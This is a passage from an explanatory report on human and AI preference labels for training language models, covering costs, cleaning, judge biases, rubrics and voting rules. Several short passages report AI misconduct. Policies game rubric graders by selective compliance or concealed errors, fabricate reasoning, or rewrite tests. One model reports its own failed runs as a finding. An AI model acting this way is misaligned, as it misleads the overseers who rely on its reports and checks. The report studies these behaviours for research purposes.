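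Collecting several judgments per pair is still worthwhile when most raters can tell which answer is better. If two raters agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, and each errs independently and at the same rate on every pair, then each is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right about 93% of the time, but the two extra judgments could have been used to compare two more pairs.

### What a contract buys

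The price of a judgment varies widely. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one cent per comparison. The workers had to balance helpfulness against verbosity according to the vector (0.7071, 0.7071), which weights the two equally. Their judgments were used to evaluate a method, not to train a model. HelpSteer3 required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code.

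Lambert estimates that a small contract with a professional data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, so the early batches, which teams are most likely to discard, can make up half of the contract. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that no final model used, and calls this "the cost of doing business".

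This waste is hard to avoid because vendors schedule raters weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code. A buyer whose model is late can't easily postpone the work. If the training software isn't ready either, the team can't tell the vendor what to fix, and the data goes unused until it is out of date.

The need for on-policy data raises the cost, because comparisons bought for one model are less useful for the next. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that are still paying, in the last weeks of a contract, for comparisons of answers from models they don't trust.

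Large developers have handled this by repeatedly buying new comparisons. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected more than a million over the 14 stages. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. For a developer training a newer model, it is cheap but off-policy, because its answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

Corrections that serve as examples to imitate probably stay useful longer than comparisons, and this would offset some of their higher price. Lambert notes that the on-policy requirement does not apply to answers written by people, because developers use them to train the base model directly.

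### Cleaning the data afterwards

Developers can also try to remove bad labels after buying them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 automatic cleaning methods on four public datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, then had an AI judge compare the resulting models' answers.

The most consistent cleaning method used a committee of six public reward models. It dropped a pair whenever more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. Models trained on the remaining data tied with or beat those trained on the uncleaned data on 65% to 77% of test prompts, depending on the dataset. With a single AI judge instead, the range was 47% to 73%.

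Dropping suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. When Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the pairs that the committee had flagged, many had prompts that gave the model little to work with, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer was very good, so reversing the label could not help. When the method let them choose how much to drop, they got the best results by dropping around 20% to 30% of the data. On a $500,000 contract, that would be $100,000 to $150,000 worth of data.

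These gains are probably real but smaller than they look. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%, and each result comes from only 200 prompts. Nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong, so Yeh and Li could not check whether a method had caught actual errors. Automatic cleaning also replaces some of the raters' judgment with that of AI models. It would remove the 60 votes for the reassuring chest-pain answer if the committee can recognize the warning signs of heart disease, but the other 40 if the committee favors the same answer as the majority.

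### Who writes the prompt

If a dataset lacks the comparisons needed to explain raters' choices, cleaning cannot add them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this problem is common because developers often collect comparisons opportunistically, when a user types a question, sees two answers and picks one. The same person then determines both what the answers are about and how to judge them.

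In one of their examples, doctors ask about obscure conditions and like answers full of jargon, while other people ask simpler questions and like plain answers. A reward model trained on the combined data could learn to favor jargon based on the topic instead of the reader. It would then give a high score to an answer written for a specialist, even when a worried patient asked about the obscure condition. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, since patients who ask specialist questions remain rare in it. Statisticians call the reader's expertise a confounder, a hidden cause of both the question and the preference.

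Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. They used an existing version of the data that adds artificial labels for the missing combinations of goal and prompt type, and trained reward models that were given each rater's goal. When each goal appeared with only one type of prompt in training, accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations fell to just below 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed the combinations, and also when the model's design discouraged reliance on the type of prompt.

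Reward models can also fail to separate qualities that usually occur together, even without hidden differences between raters. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers, truthful answers also tend to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from it in which they controlled this correlation and set the true reward themselves. At a correlation of 0.6, reward models correctly predicted 67.8% of preferences on similar data, but only 59.7% when the two qualities conflicted. Enough data would in principle separate the two qualities, but the cases needed to do so are scarce.

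Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's preferred remedy is to assign prompts to raters at random and to vary one quality of an answer at a time. The drawback of random assignment is that raters judge answers to prompts they didn't write, so they may have to guess what the writer wanted, as OpenAI's contractors did. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should judge answers to their own prompts, since they may reward flattery. Having a second person judge the answers makes long conversations impractical, because somebody has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters for their reasons. This may be the best argument for collecting comments, because a reason can show what a rater was trying to achieve in a way that a choice alone can't.

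### An equal-budget test

To find out whether richer feedback is worth its price, researchers would need to spend the same amount on each format. They could use one model, one set of prompts and one pool of raters, and spend, say, $100,000 each on plain choices, graded choices, scores, corrections and choices with comments. The cheaper formats would cover more pairs or more raters per pair. In one group, each rater could answer at least two comparisons, since Halpern and colleagues show how much that reveals about differences between raters. The researchers would also need a training method for each format that uses all of its information, because in HelpSteer2 the gain from recording preference strength depended on the loss function.

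HelpSteer2 comes close to this design, but its raters gave every kind of feedback on every pair, so it cannot show what a developer gives up by paying for the longer task. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists how to choose a format for a given task and budget among the underexplored questions. Song considers unified comparisons of such choices "inherently difficult" because results depend on the model, dataset, scale and evaluation method. The best format may well differ between casual conversation, where a quick choice captures most of what matters, and long calculations, where the trainer needs to know which step went wrong.

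The choice of final test could determine which training method scores best. A test made of majority choices would favor training on choices, for the same reason the HelpSteer3 analysis did. A fairer test would include questions like the chest-pain prompt, where specialists know which answer is better but most raters don't.

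## Human labels or AI labels

A frontier AI model can compare two answers for less than a cent, while Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at $1 to more than $10. Training on an AI judge's choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rest of the procedure can stay the same, because a reward model can learn from either kind of comparison. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias.

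Bias usually does more damage than random error. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so raters' random mistakes largely cancel out. If a judge always favors a confident tone, those errors don't cancel, and the reward model learns to treat confidence as quality. Human mistakes don't cancel either in cases like the chest-pain one, where most raters make the same mistake.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

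To label the chest-pain pair, a developer gives the judge a prompt with the user's question, the two answers marked A and B, and an instruction to choose the better one. In early versions, the prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the developer checked the judge's probability of continuing with "A" or "B". If A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, A's share of their combined probability was 75%. The developer could record A as the winner or keep the 75% as a softer label. Judges now more commonly write their reasoning before naming a winner.

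The order of the answers can change an AI judge's verdict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google gave AI judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. The largest judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, so its preferred answer changed with the order. The smallest did so for 56%. These models are old, but Song still lists a preference for the first answer among the known biases of AI judges.

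Developers can correct for a judge's bias toward the first answer by asking it twice, with the order swapped. Suppose the judge favors the reassuring answer by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and being first adds 1 to an answer's score. The judge then picks the reassuring answer with probability σ(0.4 + 1), or 80%, when that answer comes first, and σ(0.4 − 1), or 35%, when it comes second. Averaging the two score gaps, 1.4 and −0.6, gives 0.4, which removes the effect of position. Swapping doesn't correct a bias toward a confident tone, because an answer's tone is the same in either position.

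### Written principles

A judge also needs a standard. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term RLAIF, used a written list of principles called a "constitution". The method used these principles twice.

In the first stage, the model answered a prompt, criticized its answer using a principle from the list, and rewrote it. The model repeated this for several rounds with different principles, and the developers then fine-tuned it on the final version. In the second stage, a judge received a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. The developers trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way. Anthropic used AI labels only for harmlessness, and human raters still compared answers for helpfulness.

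Written principles make the standard public and easy to change, but they cannot include everything a good rater knows. A cardiologist reading the chest-pain question would notice the words "on the stairs", because tightness that comes with exertion is more worrying than tightness at rest. Few people would think to put this in a list of principles for a general assistant. An AI judge told to prefer the less harmful answer will choose correctly only if it has already learned this fact and applies it, and one told to prefer the more caring answer might choose the reassurance.

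The leading developers have since moved toward broader standards. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic said it generally favors good judgment over strict rules, and that Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. According to Lambert, Anthropic has also experimented with principles written by members of the public.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant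 to teach models why the principles matter.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how to score responses. A broad value such as care covers situations that no rule anticipates, but it requires more interpretation. If an AI judge applies it, the label depends more on the judge's training and less on the written text.

### Rubrics

A rubric instead breaks the standard into a list of small criteria for one prompt. A language model usually writes the rubric, and a judge marks an answer against each criterion. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The judge can check some of the ten criteria just by counting, such as whether the answer names exactly five artifacts, but still needs taste for others, such as whether it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery".

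Lambert also reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics. They call for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of 1 to 5 for good qualities and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A rubric in that style for the chest-pain question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reassuring answer | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that chest tightness on exertion can signal heart disease | 5 | 0 | 5 |
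| Tells the user to see a doctor promptly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Addresses the question about stress | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has a warm tone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Calls one cause very likely without an examination | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 13 |

The warning now wins by a wide margin, although 60 of the 100 raters preferred the reassurance. But the result depends on the first two criteria. If the person writing the rubric had not known about the heart risk and had left those criteria out, the two answers would tie at 3 points each.

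The weights also let an answer make up for missing one criterion by meeting others, which the author may not want. An answer that met every other criterion but never mentioned a doctor would score 10 out of a possible 15. The science instructions define a criterion as essential if a response that fails it is invalid, but adding up the weights doesn't enforce this. To enforce it, a developer has to require an answer to meet the criterion before it earns any points.

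Rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, and Lambert reports meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rubric grading among the settings where a policy can learn to exploit its evaluator, for instance by complying selectively or concealing errors. An answer could mention heart disease and a doctor in one sentence, then spend three paragraphs explaining why the user needn't worry. It would satisfy both 5-point criteria but still leave the user with the wrong impression.

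### Checkable rewards

For some tasks, a program can replace the human or AI judge during training. It runs the model's code against a set of tests, or compares the model's final number with the known answer, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. These rewards have little noise, and a persuasive tone cannot influence them.

People still exercise judgment, but earlier, when they write the test. A test for a sorting function might check three lists, and code with only those three results written into it would pass. The test also wouldn't measure whether the code is readable or safe to run. In mathematics, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it and invented the steps. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that this encourages models to fabricate their reasoning, and that models acting as agents may even rewrite the tests.

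Outside these fields, a check tends to measure something only loosely related to quality. A program could confirm that an answer to the chest-pain question contains the word "doctor", but the answer "There is no need to see a doctor" would pass.

### How closely judges match people

Early results favored AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to compare each with a model given only supervised fine-tuning. On summaries, people preferred the AI-labeled model 71% of the time and the human-labeled model 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-labeled model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-labeled model's.

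These tests covered short summaries and ordinary conversation, where most people can tell which answer is better. According to Lambert, later work with broader tests, including some reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending the most challenging pairs to people and the rest to AI judges. Lambert adds that companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage. This is weaker evidence, because no published study has shown whether human data gives developers finer control over a real product.

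AI judges do much worse on work that takes expertise and has no agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

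The gap is evidence against AI judges here, but it is imprecise. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. The human figure is also an estimate, made by drawing a score for each proposal at random from researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both.

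Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle whether this is true, but it would matter for training because preference data almost always compares answers to the same prompt.

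General ability does not seem to be enough for this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both the people and the models had too few resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might change the scores, but it would also make each label more expensive.

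The study also shows that a good human label can take a lot of work. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% after the discussions, when Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident preferences. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. A developer who buys single, hurried labels from experts would get much of this noise.

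*IDEAlign* (2026) found a similar gap between AI judges and experts in education. It compared automatic methods of measuring whether two ideas about a student's work are alike. An AI judge beat the other methods by 11% to 18% but fell short of the experts, so the paper recommends using it to sort cases, not to replace human review.

### Preference for their own work

A judge may also favor text that it or a related model wrote. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to choose between AI-written and human-written texts of the same kind. According to the newsletter *AI Research Briefs*, it chose the AI version for 87% to 88% of product descriptions and 77% of scientific abstracts. The AI versions might simply have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote what. Dataconomy reported that people's preference for the AI text was much weaker and less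 consistent.

A 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own outputs and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Poor judgment could produce the same pattern without any favoritism. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research, and people grade the results against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a clean one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November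 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none of which met the standard. A model that can't tell when a chart is cluttered may also approve of cluttered charts when judging.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model's bias toward its own answers, and those of its model family, persists after researchers account for quality. Researchers have proposed other explanations for the preference. The judge may recognize its own text or prefer whatever seems familiar. It may also favor a certain style both when it writes and when it judges.

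Using a judge from another developer would help if judges favor their own model family, but much less if models from several developers share the same taste. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favored stories from their own character or family only slightly. On this evidence, a developer who switches to a judge from another family may remove a small bias but introduce different tastes.

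### Correcting a judge

Several judges, like several raters, are better than one if they make different mistakes, but a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. Yeh and Li's committee of six reward models was a more consistent filter than a single AI judge, so current models' errors differ to some extent. Song describes other arrangements, in which judges debate a pair or a stronger model resolves their disagreements.

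Human audits can find errors that all the judges share, but their success depends heavily on which answers are audited. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers contains a flaw that the judge mistakes for a merit and scores 1 point above a sound answer. An expert who checks 200 answers at random has an 82% chance of seeing no flawed ones and concluding that the judge is reliable. Training then multiplies the odds of a flawed answer. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would give flawed answers 96% of the time.

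Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a better way to choose which answers experts label. A developer first trains a trial model against the uncorrected judge and samples its answers, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. Experts label this sample, and the developer uses their labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric. The real training begins after this correction. In a simplified mathematical model, the number of labels needed grows as the flaw becomes rarer if answers are chosen at random, but not if they are chosen by this method.

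In experiments on clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with the targeted samples reduced reward hacking, while ordinary samples left it in place. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the experts, so a correction alone would not be enough for a judge that can't tell good research proposals from bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

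### Matching the label to the task

Checkable rewards are the best choice for mathematics and code when the test covers most of what the developer wants. People should still read some of the solutions that pass, because they may have flaws the test doesn't check for.

The evidence supports using AI judges for summaries, everyday conversation and requests with explicit constraints, with each pair shown in both orders and the hardest pairs sent to people. AI judges also did well on harmlessness in Lee and colleagues' tests. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels later.

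Experts are still the better source of labels for research planning, design and other work where quality is hard to put into words. An AI judge can sort the easy cases, but the TASTE and Epoch results give little reason to let it decide the rest. The money is probably better spent on fewer labels from experts who have time to discuss them.

Developers can combine human and AI labels for medical advice. Doctors could write the criteria for questions like the chest-pain one, and an AI judge could apply them to thousands of answers. After a trial round of training, the doctors would review the highest-scoring answers, because those are the most likely to include one that mentions the heart risk only to dismiss it.

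## Whose preferences one reward score represents

No expert can settle how blunt a model should be, or how it should discuss religion or immigration. A reward model still gives each answer a single score, so when people disagree, the implicit voting rule in the Bradley-Terry fit determines whose preferences prevail.

### The voting rule in the loss function

Suppose raters compare three answers to such a question. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

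| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score (the last column), which is an answer's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each answer any score. B has the highest Borda score, so it gets the highest reward, even though A beats each of the other answers 60% to 40%.

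At the lowest loss, a tiny change in one answer's score barely changes the loss. This happens only when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted average, so the reward scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda scores.

In this example, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. These average to the correct 60%, but the reward model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. If the reference model writes all three answers equally often, the ideal policy with β at 0.1 gives B about 95% of the time.

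Taking majority votes first reverses the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the other votes as noise. A then wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the top reward. Voting theorists call ranking options by their number of wins the Copeland rule. Discarding the minority votes, which looks like routine data cleaning, therefore determines which group of raters has its preferred option rewarded most.

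Raters who understand the Borda rule can also exploit it. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's score falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which matters most when the raters are ordinary users with a stake in the outcome.

### Which answer is fairer

A has a good claim to be the fair choice because most raters put it first, so it wins every direct vote. But 40% of raters put A last, while nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers over answers with intense but narrower support, which the rule's critics say rewards blandness.

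To choose between the two by total benefit, a developer would need to know how much each rater gains. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A averages 0.60. If the majority instead values B at 0.1, and the minority values B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, B's average drops to 0.14 while A's stays at 0.60. Raters who always pick the answer they value more would make the same choices in both cases.

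Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons don't solve this problem. They also found that the usual fit does rank answers by their average value if individual raters' differences from that average follow the same distribution for every answer. Differences caused by passing moods and small slips of attention might meet this condition.

The condition fails when an answer matters much more to a few people than to the rest. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. If 80% of students lose 1 point by reading about the grant and 20% gain 50, mentioning it raises the average by 9.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favor the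 answer that leaves it out.

The Borda score doesn't reflect how much people care, because it uses only where an answer falls in each person's own ranking. If one person's first choice is an answer that makes college affordable and another's is one that is slightly better phrased, the two count equally. One advantage is that a small group with extreme views can't dominate the result simply by caring more.

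### Near-duplicate answers

If the dataset contained only A and B, A would score higher. Adding C, which every rater likes less than B, gives B the top score. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the data, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

Suppose the data also includes three close paraphrases of A, and raters split evenly between any two versions of A. Each version now beats its five rivals 54% of the time on average. B's average falls to 52% because it is now compared with four versions of A and only one of C, so A takes the lead even though no rater has changed their mind.

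Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard way of fitting a reward score is sensitive to near-copies of an answer in the data, and proposed a correction. Their method weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split a weight between them instead of each counting in full.

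In a test of the method, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward, but art did after near-copies were added. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies.

This experiment used a single prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how often near-copies distort real datasets. The method also needs a measure of how close two answers are, usually the distance between numerical summaries of their text. The guarantee assumes that raters value close answers almost equally, but "You should see a doctor about this" and "You needn't see a doctor about this" could be close on that measure even though raters would value them differently.

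### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda rule at least gives the preferred answer the higher score. But a real reward model can't set each answer's score independently. It also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates every score from features of the text, and a change that corrects one score also shifts others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

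In a simple version of their construction, each answer has two numerical features, and the reward is their weighted sum. Answer a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). Sixty percent of raters rank them a, b, c, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and no weight on the second.

Suppose each answer also has a near-copy. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature than c does and more of the second, by an even smaller amount. All raters prefer this copy to c, the majority because they care mainly about the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. But the fit gives the copy a lower score because it has less of the first feature, the only one that earns any reward. The large disagreements over a, b and c determine the weights, and the agreement about two nearly identical answers hardly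 affects the loss.

The example uses fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features along with the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that other researchers have shown that the failure persists even with a richer reward formula, a polynomial of limited degree. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair also sometimes violates unanimity.

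Developers can require a reward model to respect every preference that all raters share. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that considers only rankings that meet this requirement, then places the answers that win the most majority comparisons as high as possible. It works if a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each rater's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by letting each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum, with a penalty for deviating. The deviations apply only to answers in the dataset, so a deployed model can't use them. On real data with a separate label from each rater, the weighted sum without deviations still had 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

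### What comparisons can cost users

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much utility users can lose because training uses only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

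In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. A person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(k × d), where d is the difference in utility and k measures how reliably choices follow utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10. More reliable raters make the problem worse. A rater who sometimes picks the worse answer does so more often when the difference is small, so the win rate helps show how strong the preferences are, but a perfectly reliable rater chooses the same way whether the difference is tiny or huge.

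The proof of the bound uses a population whose best answer can't be identified from comparisons. Let k be 5, and suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. The other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every pair of answers then splits the population almost exactly 50-50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but no amount of such data can show which answer is special.

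RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at least about k, twice the best possible value, when k is large. With a limit on how far the policy can drift from the reference model, its distortion can grow exponentially with k. For example, suppose raters mostly compare two answers, a and b, with a popular third answer and rarely with each other. The fitted reward model then scores the popular answer correctly but can rank a and b in the wrong order. If the reference model almost never produces the popular answer, the policy can't move far enough to use it and has to choose between a and b using that ranking.

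That example requires the answers raters compared to differ greatly from the answers the reference model writes, and on-policy data would reduce that difference. Gölz and colleagues don't know how high the distortion can go when the two sets of answers match. All these figures are worst cases, so a developer can't use them to work out how much the users of a particular model are losing.

### A second comparison from the same person

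Suppose that in one population, half the raters firmly want a formal tone and half a casual one. In another population, nobody cares and everyone picks at random. One comparison from each person gives a 50-50 split in both populations. If each person judges two similar pairs, raters in the divided population will choose the same tone twice, while indifferent raters will do so only half the time.

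A developer who has learned the mix of preferences from a second comparison can optimize for something other than the average, such as an outcome that nobody strongly dislikes. Other studies in the survey by Halpern and colleagues get similar information by having raters pick the best of three answers, or by recording how long raters take to choose.

The second comparison helps only if the developer records who made it and uses a method that takes this into account. The standard fit pools all the comparisons, so it treats one person who chose the same tone twice the same as two people who agreed. Gölz and colleagues found that, as a result, their lower bound still applies to RLHF when each person makes several comparisons. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater takes almost no effort, and without one nobody can later work out who made which comparisons.

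### Changing the rule

A developer should first find out where the raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness to train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in one model's scores on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data showed a conflict that the labels didn't record.

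The researchers could then penalize disputed answers by ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. In one version, the reward model preferred the harmful answer on 13% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower. This caution suits safety questions, but on political or cultural questions it would penalize any answer that divides people.

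**Nash learning from human feedback** uses a model that predicts people's choices, and trains the policy until no other policy's answers would be preferred to its own more than half the time. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the policy gives each of the three some of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, even when the policy can drift only a limited amount from the reference model.

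That guarantee concerns the worst case, and Nash learning can do worse than RLHF in a particular case. In the example with three answers, A beats both of the others, so Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives A. With the first set of values, A gives users an average of 0.60, while B would give them 0.94. The 40% of users who rank A last still get it every time. Nash learning is a good choice for a developer who wants protection against bad aggregation, but it does not protect minorities.

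**MaxMin-RLHF** (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to protect them. It sorts the comparisons into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to raise the lowest group's score. With the first set of values, the best policy would write B 91% of the time and A 9% of the time, which gives each group an average of 0.91. In the paper's tests with simulated groups, the minority's win rate improved by over 33% compared with ordinary RLHF, and the majority did no worse.

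To find the worst-off group, a developer has to compare scores from different reward models, each with an arbitrary zero point. The developer has to set that point for each group, for example at the average score of the reference model's answers, and the choice can change which group the method protects. The method can also give a tiny group with unusual demands as much influence as everyone else combined.

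Personalization avoids having to choose between groups by giving different people different answers. If the majority prefers A and the minority prefers B, everyone could get their first choice. Developers can't train a separate reward model for every user, but Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few dimensions on which people differ, then use a handful of each user's choices to estimate where that user falls on them.

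A developer can also adapt the policy to groups of users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a version of Nash learning that does this even when the groups overlap. For each group, it matches the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. The researchers tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best fixed policy for that group could provide (a distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78% under ordinary Nash learning (a distortion of 1.28).

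Serving small groups this way takes much more data. To reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users, the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population. The developer also has to define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If knowing a user's groups doesn't help predict what they want, Brodkey and colleagues show that the worst-case guarantee can't be better than a single policy's.

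Personalization works well for tone, length and level of detail, where a user's choice mainly affects that user. It is harder to justify when an answer affects other people, or when users would choose to hear only what they already believe. Personalizing the Pell Grant answer would require the assistant to know a student's family income. A sentence telling students how to check whether they qualify would serve both groups without that knowledge. Reweighting votes can favor such an answer only if raters are shown one.

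### Who the raters have been

A better voting rule still counts only the preferences of the people a developer asks. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors in 2022, and 19 replied. Of those, about 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Casper and colleagues report that 68% of the raters Anthropic hired for its early work were white. Neither group resembles the population of the world or of any one country.

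Two public datasets were designed to broaden this range. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that matched the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many of them on values or controversial topics. In the opening turn of each conversation, they scored answers from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. The dataset links every score to the person who gave it.

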